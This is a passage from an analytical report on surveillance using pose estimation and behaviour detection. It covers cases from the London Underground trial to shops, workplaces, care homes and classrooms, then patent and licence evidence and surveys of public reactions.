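| Wheelchairs | 59 |
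| Weapons | 6 |

These totals include scenes staff acted out to train and test the software. The six weapon alerts probably came from rehearsals in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station, since TfL had no reports of real weapons. TfL asked supervisors to mark each alert as invalid, valid, or valid but needing no action. It published no totals for these categories, so the share of false alerts is unknown.

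TfL gave up on detecting aggression, partly because of the training data it would have needed, and looked for raised arms instead. Staff could also raise their arms to call for help if they couldn't reach their radio. The trial had 66 raised-arm alerts and no reported violence against staff. Some of the alerts may have been rehearsals, and passengers also raise their arms to wave or stretch, so a dashboard that lists raised arms under "acts of aggression" makes an ordinary gesture look sinister.

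Other problems arose because the rules also caught people they weren't meant to catch. The software flagged parents who walked through the ticket gates with a child as fare evaders, so TfL had to exclude anyone shorter than the gate. It correctly detected train drivers leaving through a platform-end gate, but this happened so often that staff asked TfL to remove that gate from the system. It couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, so TfL switched that alert off.

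The alerts about benches and the yellow line were meant to safeguard passengers. TfL based some of their time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts, and staff made many more announcements asking passengers to step back. But supervisors acknowledged only 36 per cent of these alerts, compared with 63 per cent of those about crime and antisocial behaviour. Use of the dashboard was voluntary and declined towards the end.

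TfL's team also looked for cases the software had missed, which most operators in France neglected to do. To improve fare-evasion detection, it watched hours of recordings and used the missed cases for further training. The number of alerts then rose sharply. This shows that a small team can check for missed events if it chooses a common one.

Fare evasion also changed the trial's privacy rules, turning a safety project into an attempt to identify people in less than a year. TfL's original rule was that the software would blur every face and keep images for 14 days. After six months, TfL extended the trial and approved unblurring the faces of people who evaded fares. It also planned to link repeat offenders' trips and keep their images for longer, so that inspectors could come to the station and stop them. Staff were supposed to report the people they recognised, but they filed only a handful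 of reports, too few to build a case.

TfL briefed supervisors face to face and consulted the trade unions, and staff told passengers when they were acting out scenes. Its review describes no general notice to passengers. The trial became widely known in February 2024, when the magazine *WIRED* reported on it using public records, according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*. Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024) quotes a campaign group calling for more transparency and public consultation. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* reports that TfL later tested software that detects people on the tracks and looked for further sites.

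TfL describes the Willesden Green system as image recognition with many detection models but does not say whether the system located people's joints. Raised arms are easy to define with keypoints, as wrists above shoulders, but a neural network can also learn to recognise them directly from images.

### Shops

An early example of pose estimation in shops is AI Guardman, which the Japanese telecoms company NTT East and the start-up Earth Eyes presented in 2018. It used OpenPose to model customers as skeletons and compared their movements with patterns its makers considered suspicious, such as looking around restlessly. When it found a match, it sent an alert to an employee's phone so that the employee could approach the customer and offer help.

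The companies said that early tests had cut shoplifting by around 40 per cent. A shop that installs new cameras and asks its staff to approach customers would probably lose less stock even if the software chose customers at random, so a fair test would have to compare it with the same shop using the cameras and staff without the software. NTT East also acknowledged that the software commonly made the mistake of flagging hesitant customers, who pick a product up, put it back and pick it up again, and employees restocking shelves. More accurate pose tracking would not prevent these mistakes, because the movements themselves resemble a shoplifter's.

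The French company Veesion sells software that looks for gestures such as slipping a product into a bag or under a coat, and sends the clip to staff. A product described as "gesture detection" may or may not use keypoints, and a shopper could not tell which by looking at the camera. The Comité d'évaluation notes that in June 2024 France's highest administrative court rejected Veesion's urgent challenge to the data protection regulator, which had found the company's software unlawful under existing rules. French politicians have since debated allowing such software in shops. One proposed amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, takes its safeguards from the Olympic trial, including rules on who may see alerts and how they must be trained.

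Case reports like these prove that a use exists, and good ones show how it changes, as at Willesden Green, but they can't show how common it is. The French trial is well documented because parliament demanded an evaluation, and the London one because a public body's records reached a reporter. Supermarkets face neither kind of scrutiny, so the number of known shops is a poor guide to the number using the software. Use by public bodies is also hard to count. The French committee heard that some local authorities were still using software that the new law did not permit, but it could not say how many.

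### Factories, warehouses and vehicles

Employers can use pose estimation to protect workers' backs. Ergonomists have long scored postures by eye with checklists such as RULA (1993), which turns the angles of the arms, neck and trunk into a score from 1 to 7. Software can measure these angles from a phone video. If it places a packer's shoulder 35 centimetres in front of the hips and 40 centimetres above them, the trunk is leaning forward by about 41 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 35/40). That scores 3 on RULA's trunk scale, which starts at 1 for standing upright and reaches 4 beyond 60 degrees. A warehouse could respond by raising a shelf.

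The same recording shows how often the packer bends, how fast they work and when they stop, so an employer can easily use an injury check to track productivity. Workers therefore need to know what the employer has promised and who can see the results.

In February 2025 the start-up Optifye.ai released a video demonstrating its camera monitoring for factory lines, in which a supervisor addresses a worker as "Number 17" and scolds him for low output. After an angry response online, the investment firm Y Combinator, which backed Optifye, deleted its posts promoting the video. The scene was staged to sell the product, so it shows what Optifye thought factory owners would buy, but not that any factory had used the system this way.

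Cameras in vehicles have a close, steady view of seated people. Fraunhofer IOSB's AktiMeter can search recordings by body pose. It also recognises activities such as eating, drinking, phoning, reading and sleeping, and can do so live on a small computer in the car. The institute offers it for research on safety and comfort, and for market research. Detecting a sleeping driver could save lives, but a fleet manager could also use the search function to find every time a driver ate at the wheel.

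In 2021 Amazon introduced cameras from the company Netradyne in delivery vans in the United States, and drivers had to consent to them to keep working. The cameras monitored the road and the driver and flagged events such as distraction or following too closely. Drivers complained to journalists that the system had marked them down for glancing at a side mirror or when another car cut in front of them. These systems rely largely on the driver's face and the road, so they are better evidence about disputes over automatic scoring than about body-pose tracking.

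Willesden Green is an unusually well-recorded case of workers influencing how a system was used, both before and after the cameras went live. TfL agreed not to use it to discipline staff or measure their performance, and did not send station staff fare-evasion alerts because unions feared that confronting passengers could lead to violence. Night supervisors later got TfL to switch off all alerts except the one for a person on the track during the hours when the station was closed and most people in view would have been colleagues.

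### Classrooms

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, in eastern China, became known for a classroom system from the camera maker Hikvision. According to press reports at the time, cameras scanned pupils about every 30 seconds and sorted their behaviour into six categories: reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and leaning on the desk. The system also classified facial expressions, such as happy, angry or surprised, and gave teachers an estimate of how attentive the class was. The school said it did not store the images.

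The six categories are mostly postures, which upper-body keypoints could separate fairly well, though the reports did not establish whether Hikvision used keypoints. As in the experiments on emotion, the software can identify a posture correctly and still misjudge what the person is doing. A pupil with their head on the desk may be asleep, ill or listening with closed eyes, and one who faces the board may not be paying attention.

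In September 2019, after a university in Nanjing drew heavy criticism for installing face recognition in classrooms, an official at China's education ministry said the ministry would restrict and regulate the technology in schools. Such reports show that classroom monitoring was in use and that it met resistance in China too, but not how many schools adopted it or whether pupils learned more.

### Gait recognition for sale

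The Chinese company Watrix took gait recognition from the laboratory to police customers. In November 2018 the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using its software, and that officials in Xinjiang, where the authorities watch the Muslim population closely, had expressed interest. The software cut a person's silhouette out of the video and modelled how it moved, so it used a silhouette method rather than pose estimation. Watrix said the software could recognise people from up to 50 metres away, even from behind or with their faces covered.

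Watrix reported 94 per cent accuracy, but without details of the test it is hard to judge how accurate the software would be on a street. At the time, it needed about ten minutes to search an hour of footage, so police could use it to look for a suspect after a crime but not to scan a crowd live.

Police in other countries have since said they used gait in an investigation, as in the Indian arrest in October 2026. Neither kind of report includes searches that found nobody or pointed to the wrong person. Suppliers and police have good reason to publicise successes, so even a long list of solved crimes would not give an error rate.

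### Falls and drowning

Fall detection in care homes is one of the easiest uses to defend, because a resident who falls at night may lie on the floor until someone comes in. A skeleton-based detector typically checks whether the hips and shoulders drop quickly and then stay close to the floor. A bedroom suits this far better than a street because the camera is near, the view hardly changes, and there is usually one person in the room.

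Even so, most alarms could be false. A commonly cited average for nursing homes is about 1.5 falls per bed per year, so a home with 60 residents would have a fall roughly every four days. If each room's camera raised one false alarm a week, staff would get about 34 false alarms for every real fall. The alarms may still be worthwhile, since a carer can check within a minute and a resident will rarely object to being asked if they are all right. Some suppliers show staff only a stick figure or a blurred picture until there is an alarm.

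The camera intrudes on privacy differently from a police camera, and in one way more, because it watches a person in the room where they undress and receive visitors, for as long as they live there. Unlike people crossing a square, residents can be asked for consent, but many have dementia, and relatives or managers may decide for them.

A fall alarm can also have other uses when it is installed in a public place. At Willesden Green, staff used the alert for a person on the floor to find several passengers who had fallen and needed help. Rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances also triggered it. TfL describes this as a chance to offer care and assistance, but staff could use the same alert just as well to move people on.

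The Billebad swimming pool in Hamburg has been testing a system to support its supervisors, using cameras above the water to look for movement patterns that may precede drowning. Hamburg's data protection authority said it was advising on the test, the first of its kind in the city (HmbBfDI, 2025). The authority praised the operator, Bäderland Hamburg, particularly for deleting the images promptly. It did not say whether the software uses keypoints, how swimmers learn about it or how many alerts it raises.

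The privacy case for the pool system is strong. Swimmers want someone to notice if they get into trouble, lifeguards already watch them, and quick deletion makes later searches by gait or build much harder. In the same statement, the authority called the police cameras on Hansaplatz a moderate use of the technology but remained very critical of biometric systems in public places. It judged these systems by what they do and where they are used, not by whether they analyse movement.

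Prompt deletion makes it harder to tell whether the pool system saves lives, unless the operator logs each alert and its outcome. Lifeguards could test the software before opening time by acting out an emergency, as TfL's staff did with falls on the station stairs. The acting would need to be realistic, because a drowning person often makes little noise and hardly waves, and software trained on dramatic performances could miss a quiet drowning.

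## What research papers, patents and licences show about surveillance use

Shops and employers rarely disclose what their cameras do, but patents are public. They often cite academic papers, so researchers can trace a method from a university to the companies that want to build on it. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) did this for computer vision, the field that includes pose estimation. It examined more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents that cite them for signs of surveillance. *Nature* published the study in June 2025.

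### Reading and counting patents

All the papers came from CVPR, the most influential computer-vision conference, and date from 1990 to 2020. The team closely read a small sample of 100 pairs from 2010 onwards, each made up of a paper and a patent citing it. Six people noted the most specific kind of human data that each technology extracts.

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
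|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things that are not human | 1% | 1% |

The top four rows make up 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents, and the top two make up 71 and 65 per cent. With only 100 papers and 100 patents, another sample could easily give figures five points higher or lower, so the difference between papers and patents may be chance. Pose estimation has no row of its own, but much of it would fall in the row for whole bodies, along with software that counts pedestrians or recognises what shoppers are doing.

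Extracting data about humans is a much broader category than watching people without their agreement. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, which covers both a physiotherapist measuring a patient's stride and the police on Hansaplatz. They defend this breadth by arguing that seemingly harmless data collection also intrudes, and that people who know they could be monitored may censor themselves. Readers who prefer a narrower definition can still use the percentages, but only as a measure of how much of this research handles data about people. The headline of Scimex's press summary, *Big Brother IS watching you!*, goes too far in adding that "most computer-vision research is for spying on people".

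Some of the patents describe surveillance in the ordinary sense. One lists automated patrols of the United States' borders with Canada and Mexico among its uses. The team also looked for technologies that keep the data entirely under the recorded person's control and found none in the sample. This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the papers don't mention storage.

Reading every document this closely would have taken years, so for the whole collection the team searched the patents for a list of words and counted any patent containing at least one of them as a surveillance patent. By this measure, surveillance patents had cited 50 per cent of the 1990s papers that any patent cited (about 332 of 664) and 79 per cent of those from the 2010s (about 1,838 of 2,327). This increase in the number of papers linked to surveillance is the fivefold rise that the study is best known for.

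That rise combines a 3.5-fold increase in the number of papers cited in any patent with a roughly 1.6-fold increase in the share of those papers linked to surveillance patents. Most of the rise therefore came from computer vision becoming a bigger and more commercial field. In Kalluri and colleagues' figures, the number of papers cited only in non-surveillance patents rose by nearly half, from about 332 to 489, although they describe it as relatively stable.

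The increase in the share is more interesting, but it depends on the word list. Some of the preprint's 57 entries are good indicators, such as "surveillance", "prison", "license plate" and "reidentification", but the list also includes "hand", "office", "street", "friend", "security" and "recommend". A simple search for "hand" would match the phrase "on the other hand", and a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count as surveillance because "pedestrian" and "street" are on the list. The team tested each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. Because the sample was so small, as many as a quarter of the patents containing a word could be irrelevant even if all ten that the team read were relevant.

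A paper also counts as linked to surveillance if just one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. If 30 per cent of all patents contain one, a paper cited by one patent has a 30 per cent chance of being counted, and a paper cited by five has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵). If papers from the 2010s were each cited by more patents than earlier papers were, the share of papers linked to surveillance would have risen even if the patents' purposes had not changed.

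Other errors make the count too low. The database linking papers to patents found only 78 per cent of the true citations, though over 99 per cent of those it found were correct. A word search also misses patents that avoid words for people. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that treated humans as one kind of "object", including a paper on classifying objects that listed "person sitting" as a category in tiny print in a figure. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, who worked on the study, said this language makes it easier for researchers to ignore the effects of their work on people.

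It is also unclear how much a patent citation proves, because a patent can cite a pose-estimation paper without using its method. Inventors cite papers to describe earlier work, and in the United States they must disclose publications that bear on whether their invention is new. Many patents never become products, and patent lawyers often list many possible uses to keep the protection broad. "Cited in surveillance patents" would describe the evidence better than the study's phrase "used in surveillance patents".

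The study also covers only one conference, CVPR, which is a sensible place to look for methods that spread widely. But clinicians who use pose estimation to study walking mostly publish in medical journals, so the study probably understates medical uses, and its percentages don't describe research on body movement as a whole.

The study's conclusion that surveillance is normal across the field is harder to dismiss. In 83 per cent of countries with at least ten papers cited in patents, surveillance patents cited most of those papers. The same was true of 74 per cent of institutions. The loose word list inflates these numbers by an unknown amount, but the pattern doesn't depend on a few specialised laboratories. In a commentary published with the *Nature* version and quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski agreed that the study shows close ties between academic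 research and surveillance by armies, police and companies.

The sample read by hand is the stronger evidence, because the researchers and inventors stated these uses themselves. It undermines the common defence that surveillance is a misuse nobody could have foreseen, but it can't show which systems police and shops have installed.

### A drone that looks for violence

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018), presented at a CVPR workshop, proposed a surveillance drone that uses pose estimation to find violent people in crowds.

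One research system sends pictures from a small consumer drone to Amazon's cloud, where a detector finds each person and a pose network locates 14 keypoints on the body. The software measures the angles between the person's limbs, and a classifier uses them to choose one of six labels: punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking, strangling or neutral. It classifies each picture separately, without tracking movement over time. It also doesn't detect weapons, so it labels a person as "shooting" if their arms are positioned as if they were holding a gun.

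The team trained and tested the system on 2,000 pictures of 25 volunteers aged 18 to 25, who pretended to attack one another while the drone hovered two to eight metres up. Of the 10,863 figures in the pictures, 5,124 were acting out violence. The classifier correctly identified 94 per cent of kicks, 92 per cent of stabbings, 89 per cent of punches, 85 per cent of stranglings and 82 per cent of shootings. The network was less reliable at locating the body parts that matter most in an attack, placing about 95 per cent of shoulders within five pixels of their true position but only about 60 per cent of wrists.

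Accuracy fell as more people in the picture were violent.

| Violent people in the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 90.6% |
| 3 | 88.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% |

No picture showed more than ten people, so none of these figures applies to a real crowd. Press reports from June 2018, including Security Today's *Drones Using AI to Spot Violent Behavior in Crowds*, gave a figure of 79 per cent for the busiest pictures.

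Singh and colleagues split the figures at random between training and testing, so the same volunteers appeared in both. This could also have happened in the 2019 emotion experiment. Accuracy on new people could be much lower.

"Eye in the Sky", a 2018 paper on a drone system for identifying violent people in crowds, gives no false-alarm rate, which is the figure a festival organiser would most need. The system's overall accuracy was 88.8 per cent on images in which nearly half the people were violent, whereas almost nobody at a festival is. If it also misclassified 11.2 per cent of peaceful people, it would flag about 1,100 people in a peaceful crowd of 10,000 each time it photographed them all.

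In a Verge report that Low (2018) reproduces in *Drones Using Artificial Intelligence Taught To Spot Violent Behavior In Crowds*, the journalist James Vincent noted that the volunteers stood well apart and exaggerated their attacks, and that the software might mistake a high-five for violence. Meredith Whittaker, who studies the social effects of AI, called the method questionable and said the researchers gave too little thought to misuse. Clark (2018), in *Import AI #98*, a newsletter on AI research, also called the acting over-done and regretted that the paper didn't discuss how states might use such a system to repress people.

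Singh told The Verge that the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had moved him, and that he hoped cameras could one day spot signs such as an abandoned bag. None of the system's five poses would have revealed a bomber. Singh accepted that the staged pictures were an imperfect guide to real use and planned to test the drones at two Indian music festivals. He suggested new rules might be needed, but had "no good answer" to the critics' worst fears.

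Singh went on to sell surveillance systems. He founded Skylark Labs, a Californian company, in 2021, according to DIO Times' *Skylark Labs and ideaForge Ink $35M Multi-Year Deal*. In March 2025 Skylark launched a mobile tower for police and event organisers that it said could detect weapons, violence and crowds forming, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Skylark Labs Scout MK I AI Tower* (2025). The company stressed privacy, saying the tower relied on "spatial sensors" instead of continuous video and checked a scene visually only after detecting a threat. Three months later, it announced that a tower at the Indianapolis 500 motor race had processed pictures from several high-resolution cameras to find "suspicious behaviors", SecurityInfoWatch reported.

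The company's announcements don't say whether the tower uses pose estimation. The company's founder and the tower's purpose connect the tower to the 2018 paper, but its method may be quite different. Patent citations have the same limitation, since a link between two documents or projects doesn't show that one uses the other's technique.

### Licences for body models

Developers can also try to control how their work is used after publication by attaching a use restriction to it. In body tracking, the clearest example is the SMPL model from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Loper, Mahmood and colleagues built the model, presented in *SMPL*, from thousands of 3D body scans. It describes a human body with one set of numbers for build and another for pose. Software can estimate those numbers from a photograph to reconstruct a full 3D figure.

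SMPL-X is a later version with moving hands and an expressive face. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Software Copyright License for non-commercial scientific research purposes* allows free use of it only for non-commercial research, education and art. The licence explicitly prohibits commercial, pornographic, military and surveillance uses, as well as training other networks for such purposes. Without the rule on training, a company could use SMPL-X to label training pictures and then sell a system that doesn't contain SMPL-X.

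Since the SMPL-X licence already rules out commercial use, its surveillance ban mainly affects public bodies and universities. A police research project might call itself non-commercial science, but the ban would still apply. The Max Planck Society, the institute's parent organisation, uses the same wording for BEDLAM, a set of computer-generated videos of people. Its terms for AMASS, a large collection of motion recordings, single out only commercial use. A university studying surveillance without a commercial partner might therefore be able to use AMASS but not SMPL-X.

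Companies can pay for different terms. Meshcapade, which holds the exclusive right to license SMPL to its customers, charges the smallest businesses 5,000 euros a year for commercial use, according to its *The SMPL Model Licenses*. The ban in the free licence doesn't automatically bind paying customers, because they sign a separate contract.

The Max Planck Society has also released part of SMPL without any such ban. Its *SMPL-BODY Creative Commons License* lets anyone who gives credit use finished 3D bodies, with a skeleton that users can pose, for any purpose. The licence does not cover the tools for creating new body shapes. The society says it wants these bodies to become a standard in 3D body modelling, and a ban on particular uses would make that harder.

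Meta's terms for SAM 3D Body are looser on surveillance. Yang and colleagues released the model under a licence that allows free commercial use. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licences, requires users to obey privacy law and bans uses prohibited by trade controls, such as military uses, weapons and espionage. The clause doesn't mention surveillance, so a shop wouldn't breach it simply by tracking customers, though it would have to check its privacy obligations. The same clause appears in Meta's *DINOv3 License*, which covers the network that SAM 3D Body uses to process images.

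A dataset licence posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, is much stricter. It appears to be Meta's licence for SA-1B, a collection of photographs, and it forbids surveillance, research relating to surveillance, biometric processing and attempts to identify anyone pictured. The people in those photographs therefore have more protection under licence terms than people in footage analysed with SAM 3D Body.

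Google takes a weaker approach with MediaPipe, the software that Aramrat and colleagues used on their tablet videos. The pose model's model card, a short document describing what the model is for, lists surveillance and identity recognition as out of scope. The card is not a contract, however, and MediaPipe's open-source licence, Apache 2.0, allows any use. A police force that bought a system built on MediaPipe could still be embarrassed by the card, and a regulator could cite it to argue that the force had ignored the developer's advice.

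OpenPose, from Carnegie Mellon University, is free only for non-commercial research by academic and non-profit organisations. The university has also offered a paid commercial licence, which excludes sport. A company building a shoplifting detector like AI Guardman would need the paid licence, which a gym or football club could not get.

### Enforcing the ban

A licensor can enforce a surveillance ban most directly through copyright. A user who breaks the SMPL-X terms automatically loses the licence and infringes copyright by continuing to use the software. The Max Planck Society could then ask a court to stop them and award damages. Registration helps a little, because people must give their details and accept the licence before downloading SMPL.

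The society also has a US patent on SMPL. Copyright does not stop someone from writing their own program that works the same way, but a patent can, even if they never accepted the licence. This gives the society some power over a surveillance company that avoided the official download.

You can't tell which body model a surveillance system uses by looking at its cameras, and a network trained with SMPL-X need not contain any SMPL-X files. Somebody would have to obtain the software or persuade an employee to talk. Access controls don't reliably show who uses a model either. Meta manually reviews requests for SAM 3D Body and refuses those from heavily sanctioned countries, but a third party has already put an identical copy on Hugging Face. That person chose to check requests too, but someone else who posted a copy might not.

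The SMPL-X licence doesn't define surveillance, so a court would have to decide whether the word covers a fall alarm in a care home or a camera that checks how warehouse workers lift boxes. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance so broadly that almost any filming of other people would qualify, including much of the research the licence is meant to allow, so a court would probably choose a narrower definition.

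Only the licensor can enforce a ban on surveillance in a body-model licence. A passer-by whose movements a system has analysed can't sue because they are not a party to the licence, and a research institute has little to gain from paying for a lawsuit on their behalf. No well-known court case has been decided on the basis of such a ban. A licensor could have settled a dispute privately, though, and some developers may have read the terms and chosen another model. Neither would leave a public record.

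## Surveys and experiments on how people react to being watched

Heidelberg University's institute of criminology asked Mannheim residents what they think of the city's police cameras in two large surveys on crime and safety, in 2020 and in the winter of 2022/23. *Mannheimer Sicherheitsaudit 2022/23* (Hermann, 2023) reports the second survey in detail, and the interior ministry summarised both for the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg.

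| | 2020 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5,214 | 5,487 |
| Had heard of the cameras | 50% | 35% |
| Average school grade | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Felt safer because of them | 51% | 58% |
| Felt less safe | 4% | 2% |
| Avoided the filmed places | 6% | 5% |
| Did not restrict their behaviour there | 95% | 96% |

German school grades run from 1, the best, to 6, so the cameras' 2.3 is a good grade. But Mannheim residents graded generously. In 2022/23 they also graded 16 other crime-prevention measures, such as cheap night taxis for women. Ten got better grades than the cameras, and none got worse than 2.5.

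The rise from 51 to 58 per cent is weak evidence for Hermann's view that the cameras' benefit has grown, because the share of respondents who had heard of the cameras fell from a half to about a third over the same period. If only those people answered the question about safety, the share of all respondents who knew of the cameras and felt safer because of them fell from about 26 to 20 per cent. If everyone answered, most of the 2022/23 respondents were judging something they had just learned about from the questionnaire.

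People's answers also differed by district. In Neckarstadt-West, a comparatively small share felt safer and a comparatively large share felt less safe, although more people still felt safer than less safe. Only 23 per cent of people in the Jungbusch knew about the cameras, compared with 44 per cent in Feudenheim. Hermann's (2024) later summary of the survey, *Das Sicherheitsaudit*, lists Neckarstadt-West and the Jungbusch among the three districts with high crime and high fear of crime. The city-wide average therefore partly reflects the views of people who live well away from high-crime areas.

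### Cameras or software

Respondents had little chance to judge the behaviour-detection software, because the police were not yet relying on its alerts. Residents who felt safer were probably thinking of the cameras and quick patrols. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many residents like police cameras. The ministry also cited them in answer to a question about how residents saw "anonymised" video surveillance, but they are weaker evidence on that, because the police were still watching and storing ordinary pictures.

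The project's vocabulary may also have helped, because people tend to respond more favourably to questions about protection than to questions about surveillance. The city and police now call the system *Videoschutz* (video protection), as does Hermann.

### Who did not answer

Both surveys began with random samples of people aged 14 or over. According to Stadt Mannheim (2024), the researchers invited 15,000 people to answer online in 2020 and got 2,179 replies (about 15 per cent). They also sent a paper questionnaire to another 10,000 people and got 3,035 replies (about 30 per cent). In 2022/23 they invited people mainly to an online survey, and 21.8 per cent replied, which Hermann calls very good for that method. The 2022/23 respondents also included volunteers from the 2020 survey.

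Hermann checked the second sample against the residents' register. Women and people in their sixties were slightly over-represented, and people in their twenties were somewhat under-represented. He reports that an earlier comparison of paper and online answers in Mannheim found very small differences in fear of crime. These checks are reassuring about age and sex, but they can't show whether people who distrust the police or the city were less willing to answer a questionnaire about safety.

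The register also leaves out many of the people the cameras film, such as commuters, tourists and people without a registered address. Rough sleepers may be in view for longer than anyone else. People who have moved away from the area because of the police presence would also be missing from the sample. Many of the registered residents who were surveyed may rarely visit the filmed places.

### What avoiding a camera means

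In 2022/23, 4 per cent of respondents said they sometimes avoided the places with cameras and 1 per cent said they often did. Another 15 per cent didn't know exactly where the cameras were, so they would have found it hard to avoid those places.

Hermann then examined who avoided the cameras. Respondents rated how bad they thought 16 kinds of rule-breaking were, and Hermann classed the tenth of the sample who took them least seriously as having low acceptance of norms. This group made up 49 per cent of people who often avoided the cameras, 39 per cent of those who sometimes did and 5 per cent of those who never did. The pattern was similar for people who restricted their behaviour in front of the cameras. Since low acceptance of norms goes with a greater readiness to commit offences, Hermann concludes that the avoidance can count as a success of the cameras, and the ministry repeated this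 conclusion to parliament.

The association is strong and may well be real. Some people who deal drugs or pick fights presumably move away from cameras, as the police would want. But Hermann's percentages imply that about six in ten avoiders were not in the low-acceptance group. If 5 per cent of a city of some 300,000 people avoid its central squares, that is well over 10,000 people, most of whom think about rules much as their neighbours do.

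The percentages also represent few people. One per cent of the sample is about 55 people, so the finding about frequent avoiders rests on roughly 27 of them, or fewer if only people who knew of the cameras answered. Some people may have skipped these questions, since about 10 per cent of the sample had low acceptance of norms by definition, but the figures for restricting behaviour imply only 6 or 7 per cent among those who answered. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age, and young people often take minor rule-breaking less seriously and may have other reasons to dislike cameras.

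Hermann accepts that filming intrudes on people's freedom and says filming would be questionable if it seriously affected their behaviour. That is a fair test, but the way he interprets avoidance makes it hard for filming to fail. If few people avoid the cameras, he concludes that the public has accepted them, and if the avoiders care less about rules, he concludes that the cameras are deterring the right people. A better survey would ask avoiders why they avoid the cameras.

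### Stick figures and faces

*Perception of Risks and Usefulness of Smart Video Surveillance Systems* (Golda, Guaia and Wagner-Hartl, 2022) reports a smaller online survey of 216 people that asked directly about surveillance using pose estimation. Respondents read an introduction to a system that analyses digital skeletons, then rated how useful it would be in 13 kinds of public place, by day and by night, on a scale from 1 to 5. Golda works at Fraunhofer IOSB in Karlsruhe, which develops the Mannheim software.

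On average, respondents found the system fairly useful, and women found it more useful than men did. Respondents rated it less useful at night for the areas around schools, amusement parks and shopping malls, which are mostly empty or closed then. Women rated it higher for car parks than for malls, while men rated it higher for shopping streets than for playgrounds or the areas around schools. Golda and colleagues suggest that women may associate quiet places with attacks on women and children, and men may associate busy ones with brawls and theft, but they didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

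The team also asked respondents to rate how risky four kinds of analysis were for their own privacy. In each case, respondents imagined that the software had detected a crime and that police were about to go to the scene, and they were told that the data would be accessible only during the recording. They rated analysis of skeletons alone as slightly risky, about the same as software that looks only for weapons. They rated video with the faces hidden as significantly riskier, and face recognition as riskier still. Men saw more risk than women across the four options and reported less trust in the government to manage the privacy risks.

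People seem to prefer stick figures to video, even when the video hides faces. This supports the developers' choice, but the respondents rated descriptions without seeing the operator's screen or their own skeleton. The system they imagined was also stricter than the one in Mannheim, where the police keep ordinary recordings too. Someone who knew that software can sometimes identify people from skeletons alone might have rated the risk higher. An experiment could test this by telling half the respondents about such identification before asking for their ratings.

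The sample was small, and the participants were fond of technology and highly educated, with more than half holding a degree. Golda and colleagues also note that they showed everyone the places in the same order, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

Hino, Shimada and Hino (2008), in *Citizens' Attitude to CCTV Installed in Public Places*, surveyed 2,827 people across Japan and found that opposition to cameras was four times as high for neighbourhood streets as for city centres. The approval in Mannheim, where the police film known trouble spots, is therefore weak evidence of how residents would feel about the same cameras outside their homes.

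Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Golda and colleagues cite an older survey of about 1,000 Europeans in which 40 per cent considered video surveillance an invasion of privacy. This is compatible with the Mannheim results, because a person can feel safer under a camera and still find it intrusive.

### Spot audits in Japan

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, sets a higher standard for acceptance. He studies streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles continuously. His laboratory's page, *Regulation of AI output*, lists the benefits he expects, such as finding abducted children and elderly people who have wandered off, and suggests fitting cameras cheaply when a city replaces its street lights.

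*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, October 2026) described Fujii's plan for preventing misuse. Each town would run its own AI systems behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the operator would declare which cameras and times it covered and what it was for. The Recorder would check the declaration against the rules and log its decision in a record that is hard to alter. It would not see the footage or the result, which protects privacy but means it can't tell whether the operator is lying. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the result for something else.

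Unannounced audits are meant to catch such lies by comparing the declaration with what the operator released. Fujii says the expected cost of getting caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. Suppose a misuse is worth 10,000 euros to an operator and auditors check one release in 50. If an audit always exposes the lie, the penalty would have to be above 500,000 euros (10,000 × 50), or the auditors would have to check more often. Audits don't close all the gaps in the scheme. An operator who gets round the firewall leaves no record, the Recorder could become too close to the operators, and the system would enforce discriminatory rules if a town adopted them. In 2025 *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* proposed the same kind of record for driverless cars, which also film pedestrians who have little control over the data.

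It is still unclear what residents would think of the audits. The favourable opinions that Zorz mentions come from residents in an earlier experiment, in which Fujii put 11 cameras on street-light poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Fujii didn't measure whether residents behaved differently.

That isn't enough by Fujii's own criteria. He counts people as accepting surveillance only if they say they accept it, if their reason is that it has helped them or done them no harm, and if they haven't changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or which gatherings they attend. Someone who says yes because the cameras are unavoidable is only resigned. The Mannheim surveys cover part of this, with questions about avoiding places and restricting behaviour, but Hermann's report gives no figures on gatherings or on people's reasons. Fujii would measure changes in behaviour with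 anonymous surveys and expects to find little avoidance. Anonymity should make people more candid, but they could still report only the changes they had noticed.

### Effects people don't notice

People may not notice how being watched affects them. Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, tested whether cameras affect how quickly the brain becomes aware of a face. In their experiment, 54 students in Australia each did a task alone in a booth. Beforehand, the researchers showed the watched group a live picture of the booth from the next room and asked them to sign a consent form for monitoring. Cameras then pointed at each student's body, face and hands, while the control group had no cameras.

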